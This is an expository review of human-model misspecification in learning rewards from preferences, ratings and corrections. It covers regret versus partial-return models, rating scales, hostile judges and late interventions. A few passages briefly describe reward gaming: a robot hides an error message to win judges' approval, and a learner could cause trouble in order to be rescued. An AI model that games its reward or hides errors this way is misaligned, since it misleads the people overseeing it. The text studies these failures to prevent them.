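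The regret model is identifiable. Clips that contain only best actions have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the preferences rank the zero-regret clips highest and show which actions are best in each situation. Any reward function that reproduces the preferences must agree about those actions.

The partial-return model has no such guarantee. One problem arises when people are perfectly consistent. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who judges outcomes will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so these rankings can't show which action is better. If people made Boltzmann-rational mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal the size of the prize.

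A more practical problem arises when runs can have different lengths. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both gain equally, but it can change the best policy. If the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal, adding 2 makes it +1 per step, and the robot will avoid the goal for as long as it can.

Comparisons between clips of a single step also give no information about the discount factor, because any value fits the preferences equally well. This applies to language models when developers treat each answer as a single step, as they often do.

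These results concern ambiguity, since they assume people follow the learner's model. They do not show that a learner using the regret model is safe when people judge by something else.

### What happens when the learner mistakes regret for return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied a true case of misspecification, in which people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return. Both models score a clip by adding up one number per step. The learner looks for the numbers that best explain the preferences and takes them to be rewards. But if the preferences come from regret, it finds the optimal advantage function instead:

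A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every worse action. In the example with a goal six steps away, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although the true reward for both is −1.

If the learner recovers these numbers exactly, the mistake is harmless. No policy can earn more than zero in total, and only a policy that always takes the best action earns zero, so the robot behaves correctly whatever discount factor it uses. It may even learn faster, because each number immediately shows whether an action was good. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the partial-return model has worked well in practice despite its poor fit to people's preferences.

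Errors in these numbers can spoil this result. Comparisons between clips of equal length still let the learner add a constant to every number. In the example, if every number is 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal counts as 1.5 and a step away as −0.5. The robot then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it will never go to the goal. In a task that should go on forever, numbers that are 0.1 too low make even the best steps count as negative, so the robot will try to end the run.

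To test this explanation, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grids. They compared a robot that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number in each situation. Adding a constant to all the numbers does not change the second robot's choices. The two robots performed differently in only 75 simulations. In 73 of these, which robot did better depended, as predicted, on whether the robot could gain or lose by going round in a loop.

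Extending clips past the end of a run with extra zero-reward steps partly fixes the problem, because it gives the learner a fixed point for its scale. In another 30 grids, this brought the highest number in each situation closer to zero, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking regret for return is not ruinous on average, but warn that it often makes a robot arbitrarily seek or avoid the end of a run.

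The mistake is also harmless only while the environment stays the same, because advantages depend on which actions were best when people made their comparisons. Suppose the shortest way to the table led through a door that has since closed. Moving forward at the door had an advantage of 0, so a robot that treats advantages as rewards would get 0 for each push against the closed door and −2 for each step back, and it would keep pushing forever. With the true reward of −1 per step, it would take the long way round.

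### When people cannot tell what is best

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this requires them to understand how the environment responds to every action. It proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people only need to understand what would happen under the policy they are evaluating.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) makes an even weaker assumption. In its model, people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the return they expect after the clip ends. The paper shows that a learner can infer people's goals even if those expectations are wrong.

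For example, suppose a viewer wrongly believes that the hallway is a dead end, and so undervalues every clip that ends there by 5. If the two clips in each pair start in the same place, the learner can fit these judgements by adding −5 to the reward for entering the hallway and +5 for leaving it. This is potential shaping, so without discounting it leaves the best route unchanged.

With demonstrations, the same false belief could make the person avoid the hallway, and the learner would have to work out why. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* therefore suggests that comparisons may require weaker assumptions than demonstrations to separate goals from beliefs. But the learner must be able to assign rewards to the hallway. If it can adjust only the reward for stepping on the rug, it may interpret the viewer's mistake as an opinion about the rug.

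Richer models also have practical drawbacks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* notes that Knox and colleagues' method relies on a fixed set of policies to estimate values, while some other alternatives to partial return do not learn a reward function.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers can also leave the model as it is and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the delivery task to test several interventions meant to change how people turned the rewards into preferences, without changing the rewards themselves. The table shows how often people's answers matched a perfectly consistent version of the target model, with and without each intervention.

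| Intervention | People per group | Target: partial return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

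Displaying the numbers works, but the designer must know the reward function to do it, so it serves only as a proof of concept. Teaching is more practical. It had large effects when people compared clips from the game they had trained on, but teaching regret had no effect in a new spaceship game. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and the researchers suspect that the regret group was tired.

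The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect. They also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, but neither produced a significant shift towards its target model.

People's preferences were already closer to regret than to partial return before any intervention, which left less room for improvement. Participants who had learned a rule in the delivery task rated how often they agreed with it on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

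The interventions generally led to better reward functions, except when people learned to judge by partial return in the delivery task. Their answers then fitted the partial-return model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of identifiability. A more accurate human model doesn't help if answers that follow it don't contain enough information to identify the right reward function.

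The evidence for the practical interventions is also limited. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated answers from the same person as independent. About a quarter of answers still broke the rule people had just learned. A designer who relies on training would also have to check that people keep following the rule after hours of work.

### Near-certain preferences

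Another weakness of comparisons is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a tiny change in people's answers has a large effect on the learned rewards when people almost always agree. With β = 1, if people prefer one option with probability p, the model implies that its return is higher by ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising p from 50% to 51% increases this difference by 0.04, but raising it from 98% to 99% increases it by 0.70.

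*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows how such errors spread to other pairs. Suppose people prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. Two learners could each estimate the first probability to within about one percentage point, yet one would predict that people prefer A to C 96% of the time and the other 50%.

Misspecification can cause the same trouble even with unlimited data. Suppose the people giving feedback sometimes press the wrong button, or one of them always gives the opposite of the right answer. The table shows what a learner would infer from direct comparisons if it assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

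| Who gives the answers | Inferred difference when the true one is 2 | Inferred difference when the true one is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| People who fit the model | 2 | 8 |
| People who press the wrong button 1% of the time | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Three people who fit the model and one who reverses every answer | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The learner still ranks the options in every pair correctly, but it underestimates large differences much more than small ones, so it makes bad trade-offs. For example, if one person in four reverses every answer, the learner will give up a gain of 8 to get two gains of 2.

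### Judges who are careless or hostile

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating how far to trust each judge. Each judge has a trust value, α, which works like a separate β except that it can be negative. The learner follows judges with a positive α, largely ignores those with an α near zero, and reverses the answers of those with a negative α. It estimates these values together with the reward function, and the judges do not need to compare the same pairs.

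Preferences alone cannot show which judges are hostile, because flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the probability of each preference unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues rely on a majority to resolve this. Their learner starts with equal trust in every judge and no reward differences, so its first step follows the side with more judges. Later steps increase its trust in the judges who agree with that side.

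The learner found the right direction in all 200 simulations with three reliable judges and one hostile judge, but never did with one reliable judge and three hostile ones. When the learner instead began with large random reward differences, its success rate with three reliable judges fell to 36%.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots. In one manipulation task, where one judge in four was hostile and consistently reversed their answers, their robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward function. The best of the other methods succeeded about half as often as theirs, and a standard method that trusted all judges equally hardly ever succeeded. The other methods were not designed for hostile judges, however. When the fourth judge answered at random instead, every method learned something and the gap was smaller.

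A consistently hostile judge can even be more useful than a random one, because the learner can reverse the hostile judge's answers. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable and three random judges produced an average score of 263. Replacing one random judge with a hostile one raised the average to 533. Each average covers only five runs, and the same kind of replacement did not help in one of the four groups tested. A judge who is hostile only some of the time is less useful, and the learner mostly ignores them.

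The judges in these experiments were all simulated, and each had a fixed reliability. Real people may judge one kind of task well and another badly, which a single trust value cannot capture. The method also measures trust by agreement with the majority, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that most judges share. For example, if nobody can see that the robot has hidden an error message, the judges who reward it for a clean screen will all look reliable.

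## Are ratings more fragile than comparisons?

A comparison shows which of two runs a person prefers, but not directly by how much. A rating seems to show both. If the owner of the cup-carrying robot gives the way round 9 points out of 10 and the direct route 4, the learner gets an order and a difference of 5 points. Judgements that give an amount are called cardinal, and those that give only an order are called ordinal. To use the extra information in a rating, the learner has to assume something about how people use the scale.

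A cautious designer could collect ratings and use only their order, ignoring the distances between them. But Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this order may not contain all the information that direct comparisons would. The data processing inequality, a rule from information theory, holds that processing data cannot add information to it. They argue that the rule does not apply here because a person's direct comparison of two things is new data, not a rearrangement of the scores they would have given.

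### Seven tasks, two ways of asking

Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants. Some gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher number. The researchers then checked whether each participant's consecutive numerical answers were in the right order, counting a tie as half an error.

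| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in sorted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
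| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate in every task. The researchers sorted each participant's own answers, so someone who used the scale in an unusual but consistent way would still have produced the right order. The additional errors must therefore come from noise, not from differences in how people use the scale. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and checking which score is higher. For example, many people can hear which of two piano notes is higher, though few can estimate a note's frequency in hertz.

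The evidence is weaker for judgements of what is good, which matter most in reward learning. Only the tagline and search-result tasks involved opinions, with gaps of 2 and 5 percentage points. These two tasks had no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between participants. The participants also earned only 20 cents per task, which gave them little incentive to score carefully.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, people gave ratings faster than comparisons. Twenty people trained simulated robots for 30 minutes with each method, in random order, and gave 14.0 ratings per minute and 8.7 comparisons per minute. However, each comparison requires watching two clips, so they got through about 17 clips per minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

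In the two tasks with a known reward function, the robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The participants also found ratings less demanding. But they had only two ratings, good and bad, which left little room for disagreement about the scale. Each task had only six or seven participants.

### How much noise a comparison can tolerate

A comparison is usually less noisy than a rating, but it carries less information, since it has only two possible answers. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about this trade-off. In their model of ratings, a score is the item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. For comparisons, they use the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. The person comparing two items perceives the true difference in quality plus normally distributed noise with standard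 deviation σ_o, and picks the item that seems better.

Suppose n answers are spread evenly over d items. For the best method of estimation, the worst-case squared error per item is

- d · σ_c² / n for ratings
- between 0.0008 · κ · d · σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) · d · σ_o² / n for comparisons.

Here κ = p · (1 − p), where p is the probability that a person picks the best possible item over the worst possible one. Both errors depend on n and d in the same way, so which kind of feedback is better depends only on the noise, not on how many answers are collected. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends this result to a wider class of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

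The theorem's bounds are too far apart to locate the threshold. If p is 90%, comparisons are certain to do better than ratings only when σ_c is more than 25 times σ_o, and ratings are certain to do better only when σ_c is less than a hundredth of σ_o.

With two items and many answers, a direct calculation gives an exact threshold. If the items are almost equally good, comparisons produce the smaller error whenever σ_o is below about 1.6 times σ_c. That threshold falls to about 0.7 times σ_c if the true difference is twice σ_o, and to about a quarter of σ_c if it is three times σ_o. When one item is obviously better, nearly everyone picks it, so another identical answer adds little, and ratings are better for measuring the difference.

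Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the pooled answers of five people at a time. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings, after all values were rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with ratings. The researchers advise designers to measure the noise in both kinds of feedback on a few items with known answers before choosing.

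### When the scale is distorted

If the learner's model allows for noise, the learner just needs more data. A distorted scale is a different problem because the learner may not know about it. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that makes one-step decisions, averages people's ratings and treats the result as the reward. Each action has a fixed true reward r, and its average rating is h(r) for some unknown increasing function h. The average ratings therefore put the actions in the right order, but the distances between them may be wrong.

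Their main example is h(r) = r², with rewards between 0 and 1. They describe it as a model of opinionated raters who mark bad things down and good things up, but squaring lowers every score between 0 and 1. It also makes poor options hard to tell apart. An action worth 0.1 gets an average rating of 0.01, barely above the 0 given to a worthless one.

This slows learning. With n ratings, the noise in an average is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The learner can separate a worthless action from one worth r only when r² exceeds this noise, so r has to exceed about 1/n^(1/4). Ji and colleagues proved that in the worst case the performance loss shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4), even when the learner has ratings of every action. With comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, they proved that the loss shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/√n. At these rates, halving the loss takes about 4 times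 as many comparisons but 16 times as many ratings.

Ratings can do even worse when people have rated some actions only a few times. A standard precaution is to subtract a safety margin from the average rating of those actions. Ji and colleagues showed that a margin based only on the variance of the noise in the ratings can be too small if that noise occasionally takes extreme values. The loss then stays above a fixed level however many ratings the learner collects. A learner that knows the full shape of the noise can avoid this, but they consider that unrealistic.

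So far, the analysis has favored comparisons by assuming that raters are biased and people making comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues therefore also let people compare distorted values, so that the Bradley–Terry formula contains h(r) instead of r. For a choice between two actions, they proved that the number of ratings needed to find the better one is less than 0.25 · σ² times the number of comparisons, where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer answers whenever σ² is 4 or less, which allows a standard deviation up to twice the width of the 0-to-1 rating scale.

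The model of comparisons is noisy too. It sets β at 1 and keeps all values between 0 and 1, so the modeled people pick the best possible action over the worst possible one only 73% of the time. Comparisons would need fewer answers if people were more reliable than that.

Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have no provable advantage over ratings when both are equally biased and noisy. If comparisons work better in practice, it must be because people make them with less bias or noise, which only studies of people can establish. The experiments by Shah and colleagues support the claim that comparisons are less noisy, but they do not test whether people distort differences less when comparing than when rating.

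### A distortion that more data cannot correct

In the one-step decisions that Ji and colleagues study, a distortion that preserves the order of the ratings only delays learning the right answer. But when outcomes depend on chance, the same kind of distortion can cause a permanent error.

Suppose a robot can choose a safe action that always leads to an outcome worth 0.6, or a gamble with an equal chance of an outcome worth 1 or 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. People rate the outcomes, and their ratings are the squares of the true values. The safe outcome is rated 0.36, while the gamble's outcomes are rated 1 and 0, which average 0.5. A robot that treats the ratings as true values therefore chooses the gamble and loses 0.1 on average. More ratings make it more confident in this choice, even though the ratings rank all three outcomes correctly.

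Comparisons of the same outcomes may or may not help. The table shows what a learner would infer about the safe outcome from unlimited feedback if it assumed β = 1 for comparisons and already knew the other outcomes were worth 1 and 0.

| How people give feedback | Inferred value of the safe outcome | The learner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| They rate each outcome with the square of its value | 0.36 | Gamble |
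| They compare true values with β = 1 | 0.6 | Safe action |
| They compare squared values with β = 1 | 0.36 | Gamble |
| They compare true values and never make a mistake | Anything between 0 and 1, if the learner uses only the order | Undecided |

Comparisons solve the problem only if the distortion arises when people turn their impression into a number. If the impression itself is distorted, ratings and comparisons contain the same error. If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal only the order of the options, which may not determine the best choice, as in the earlier example of a gamble for a prize of unknown size.

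A designer could instead ask about the actions before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who judges the gamble by its average value of 0.5 would rate it 0.25, below the 0.36 for the safe action. They would also prefer the safe action in a direct comparison. The order is enough when people judge the same options that the learner has to choose between.

### Raters with different scales

Another difficulty is that different people may use the same rating scale differently. A common remedy is to estimate how lenient each person is and correct for it. But the machine-learning researcher John Langford, who tried this as a chair of a large conference in 2012, found it "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, cite his experience and ask what a learner can do if all it assumes about people's scales is that each person gives better items higher scores.

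In the simplest case Wang and Shah study, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Suppose the items are worth 0.2 and 0.8, and one reviewer reports the true value while the other adds 1. The item that goes to the lenient reviewer always gets the higher score, so a learner that picks the higher-scored item is right only half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no deterministic rule beats a coin toss for all possible scales. With more reviewers per item, picking the item with the higher mean or median score isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss either.

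Surprisingly, a rule that involves chance does carry one. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2,

where the gap is the difference between the scores and w is a function that rises with the gap, such as gap / (1 + gap). If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2. The gap is 1.6, and the rule picks the better item 81% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 1.2 and 0.8. The gap is only 0.4, so the rule trusts the scores less and picks the better item 36% of the time. The average is 58%. The rule works because the gap favours the better item more when the higher scorer has it than it favours the worse item when the assignment is reversed.

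Wang and Shah also proved that, when every possible ranking of a set of items is equally likely, a method based on this rule recovers the true ranking more often than any method that uses only the order of each reviewer's scores. This contradicts the common belief that badly calibrated ratings are useful only for their order. But the gain is small. In simulations with two reviewers, the rule was right about 55% of the time when one of them added 1 to every score. When both were perfectly calibrated, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, whereas picking the item with the higher score would always have been right.

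The result doesn't show that designers should prefer ratings to direct comparisons. It assumes that people's scores put items in the same order as their comparisons would, and Wang and Shah say this may not hold for quick online tasks like those of Shah and colleagues. In the two-item case, one reviewer who saw both items would be enough to determine their order.

### Four classes or twelve

People use scales very differently when they rate a robot's behaviour. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people rate short runs of two simulated robots, with 100 ratings per robot. The participants chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one run into certain classes. They also often gave different ratings to runs with similar scores under the task's built-in reward function.

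Assuming five evenly spaced classes would have been wrong for most of these people. White and colleagues avoid this assumption by fitting the class boundaries to each person. If someone calls 70% of clips good, the learner sets the boundary so that 70% of clips have a predicted return above it. But their method still pulls the predicted returns within each class towards the middle of that class, as if all good clips were about equally good. Kharyal and colleagues showed that this can exclude the true reward function even if the person never makes a mistake.

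The paper's method, R4, keeps only the order of the classes. It repeatedly takes one run from each class, ranks these runs by predicted return and penalises the learner when the ranks differ from the person's classes. If the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions that fit best are exactly those that rank every run in a higher class above every run in a lower one.

With the eight participants' ratings, robots trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher scores than those trained with White and colleagues' method (p < 0.006 for both robots). R4 performed about as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave no comparisons, so the study shows that a learner can learn from ratings on irregular scales, but not that ratings are better than comparisons. R4 did outperform several comparison-based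 methods, but those tests used simulated feedback.

The number of classes also matters. In a test where one of the researchers rated a running robot, White and colleagues got better results with three to seven classes than with two or eight, though they did only three runs for each number of classes. They suggest that it is hard to give each class a clear meaning when there are too many.

People's standards may also change during training. A person might rate a wobbly walk as good while the robot keeps falling over, but as poor once it has learned to run. R4 allows for this by letting the designer merge or add rating classes. Comparing two wobbly walks does not require this adjustment, as long as the person's idea of what makes a walk better stays the same.

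### What an order leaves out

The strongest argument for cardinal feedback is that comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so they can't always settle trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no method using only the order of people's preferences can always find the language model they like best. In their proof, model A gives the better answer to one prompt and model B gives the better answer to another. Two people agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only comparisons has to choose the same model for both people, and it will be wrong for one of them.

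In one example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, while model B improves the style of two other answers, each worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better.

A learner using the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people prefer one option. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one that has it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the learner would treat both improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency is unknown.

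Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, which reportedly took 6% to 10% longer than plain comparisons. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale.

They then built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could also say which model they preferred overall. A learner trained on the amounts favoured the model people preferred in 90.3% of 401 trials, while DPO, which used only the order, did so in 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%.

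In a larger experiment with ordinary language-model training, the two methods predicted which answer people preferred about equally well, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When pairs with larger amounts counted for more, the learner trained on amounts did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%. It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, because it had learned to concentrate on the answers that people considered important.

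To use these judgements, Whitfill and Slocum assume that an improvement worth $5 to someone is exactly five times as good as one worth $1, and nobody had to pay what they offered. Suppose people state only the square root of what an improvement is worth to them. A correction worth 9 then counts as 3, while small improvements worth 1 each still count as 1. The learner correctly prefers the correction to two small improvements, but wrongly prefers four small improvements to the correction. The distorted amounts are still useful in this example, because a learner that only counts wins would wrongly prefer the small improvements in both cases.

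People also saw both answers and judged the difference between them, so the amounts are not ratings in the usual sense. The study therefore supports asking people how much better one option is, but not necessarily asking them to score each option separately.

### Ranking the differences

Some researchers try to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another without taking numerical ratings literally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded comparisons, in which people say whether one answer is slightly, moderately or significantly better. The learner estimates from the data how large a difference in reward each label represents, instead of assuming the labels are evenly spaced.

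*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on an even weaker assumption. It ranks comparisons by strength of preference, using a clue such as how quickly the person answered, since faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. Because some people are slower than others, it ranks each person's comparisons separately. It then fits a reward function in which stronger preferences correspond to larger differences in reward.

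Such a ranking is enough to choose between the safe action and the gamble. The safe outcome is better than the worst one by 0.6, and the best outcome is better than the safe one by 0.4. A learner that knows only that the first difference is larger can conclude that the safe outcome lies more than halfway from worst to best, and therefore beats an even gamble between those two. The conclusion holds however people distort the sizes of the differences, as long as the larger one stays larger.

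In simulations with artificial response times, Kaufmann and colleagues' learner needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a standard Bradley–Terry learner to reach the same performance. They confirmed by randomly shuffling the times that this advantage depended on informative response times. Real response times are harder to interpret, because a person may take longer to choose when the text is complicated, even if their preference is strong. The learner can reduce this problem by ranking only comparisons of similar difficulty, but this requires information about what makes a comparison difficult.

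## What do corrections and stops reveal if the person's reasons are misread?

People usually compare or rate a robot's behaviour after watching it. Corrections and stops come while the robot is still moving, so the person has little time to think and must guess what the robot will do next. The learner has to infer why the person stepped in at that moment and why they did nothing the rest of the time.

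### How a push becomes a preference

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to the table, and its owner briefly pushes it downwards. Like Jeon and colleagues, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, read the push as a smooth bend in the planned path and as a Boltzmann-rational choice among all possible pushes. In their version, the cost of a push u is

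cost(u) = θ · Φ(bent path) + w · ‖u‖².

Here Φ lists features of the path, such as its distance from the table, and θ holds the weights that the robot has to learn. The number w sets how much the person minds the effort of pushing. After each push, the standard method changes the weights by a small step η:

new θ = old θ − η · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)).

If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot raises the penalty for distance from the table.

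This reading can go wrong if the robot misjudges the effort. Suppose lowering the cup by u centimetres gives the owner a benefit of b · u and takes w · u² in effort. The push that maximises benefit minus effort is u = b / (2w). If pushing is twice as hard for a frail owner as the robot assumes, the owner pushes half as far, and the robot infers half the true benefit.

The robot also assumes that the person knows where it was going. If the robot was about to turn away from the rug but the owner expected it to go straight across and pushed it aside, the robot will conclude that the owner wants it to stay even further from the rug. *MILE* (2025) therefore models the person's expectations. In this model, a person steps in only if their own action is better than the one they expect from the robot, by a margin that depends on the effort of stepping in. If stepping in takes no effort, they may do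 it continually.

In that model, doing nothing is also informative, because it implies that the expected action was good enough. Bobu and colleagues' robot learns only when someone pushes it, so it learns nothing from inaction, but it also can't mistake the owner's absence for approval.

### When the robot does not represent the reason for a push

An owner may push a robot's arm for a reason that the robot's model can't represent. For example, the model may include the cup's distance from the table but not its angle. An owner who twists the arm to straighten the cup will probably also change that distance a little. A standard robot will attribute the push to distance, because its model contains no other explanation.

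Bobu and colleagues test whether any known feature explains the push by checking how efficient it was. They estimate a separate β for each push:

β̂ = k / (2w · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way. Suppose the robot knows only about height. If the owner pushes with a force of 10 downwards and 2 sideways, the difference in the denominator is 104 − 100 = 4. If the owner pushes with 2 downwards and 10 sideways, it is 104 − 4 = 100, so β̂ is 25 times lower. Someone who only wanted to lower the cup would hardly have pushed so hard sideways.

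To interpret β̂, the researchers first collected pushes from 12 people they had told what to correct. This showed them which values were typical when the robot knew the relevant feature and when it did not. The robot uses these data to estimate the probability that a known feature explains a new push, and scales its usual update by that probability. If no known feature explains the push, the robot keeps its old weights and carries on. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings it could stop and ask for clarification instead.

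In a test of the method, another 12 people corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup to the table. In two tasks the arm moved too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot's final behaviour was closer to the target with the estimated β than with a fixed one (p = 0.001). When the feature was included, the two methods performed equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better.

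The method degrades gracefully only in a limited sense, because the robot avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person wants. It also has trouble telling a push made for an unknown reason from a clumsy one. A person with poor control of the arm may push inefficiently even when correcting its height, and the robot will then learn too little from the correction.

A worse failure occurs when a feature missing from the robot's model is correlated with one the model includes. Bobu and colleagues also applied their approach to demonstrations, asking people to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the demonstrated paths also stayed far from a laptop. Because the robot's model included the laptop but not the person, the robot confidently inferred from one such path that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that passed near the laptop while avoiding the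 person lowered its confidence. The safeguard therefore depends on observing people in enough different situations to separate the two explanations.

### People take over late, and in their own way

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people took over from a robot after a stretch in which it had made no progress or had lost ground. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times. In the study, eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the corrections. The results contradict an assumption built into many learning algorithms, that a takeover means the robot's latest action was bad.

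The corrections were also poor evidence of the best action. They were further from optimal than full demonstrations by people, and the robot's final policy often took better actions than the corrections did in the same situations. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the second gap to differences in strategy. There may be several good ways to do a task, and a supervisor who hasn't seen the robot's whole policy may steer it towards a different one. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. A robot that treats every takeover as a preference will learn that grasping from the right is a mistake.

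In one simple proposed model, a person is likely to step in if the value of the situation has risen by less than some threshold over the last few steps. Six learning methods finished in the same order with supervisors simulated this way as with real people. A model based on single bad actions reproduced the order less well. The test was small, with two tasks and four people in the comparison of methods, but it suggests that a wrong model of when people step in can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

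Their own method treats corrections as hints about what to try. The robot gets a bonus for actions taken during a takeover, but the bonus does not count towards the value of the steps that led to the takeover. Otherwise, the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. With real people supervising simulated robots, this method outperformed the alternatives, including one that imitated the corrections. The robot also received a separate signal for completing the task, so bad corrections could slow its learning but not redefine its goal, as they could for a robot that has to infer its goal from corrections.

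Supervisors can also intervene late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a simulated car. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over when a crash was already unavoidable. A late takeover shows the car how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues also expect delays to grow as people come to trust the system, so a model of the supervisor that fits at the start of training may not fit later.

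One method in their comparison treats behaviour well before a takeover, or without one, as good. On a simulated highway this was disastrous:

| What the learner takes from the supervisor | Share of runs ending in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|
| Actions during takeovers only | 85% |
| The same, and the lack of a takeover as approval | 100% |
| The same, with the supervisor's report of how late each takeover was | 34% |

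In the third method, the supervisor rates the delay on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that nobody could prevent. The learner then assumes that a stretch ending in a takeover was worse than one without a takeover, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant in the first case as in the second. Comparing stretches this way doesn't require knowing the exact delay. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' reports with much rougher labels, the failure rate rose to 58%, still lower than with the other methods.

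Treating silence as approval did not always hurt. On a simulated roundabout, the method that did so failed in 30% of runs, while the method that learned only from the actions during takeovers failed in 36%. But Zhu and colleagues also showed that lateness itself makes learning worse. With equal amounts of data from simulated supervisors, a humanoid robot that learned from the latest takeovers failed about three times as often as one that learned from the earliest.

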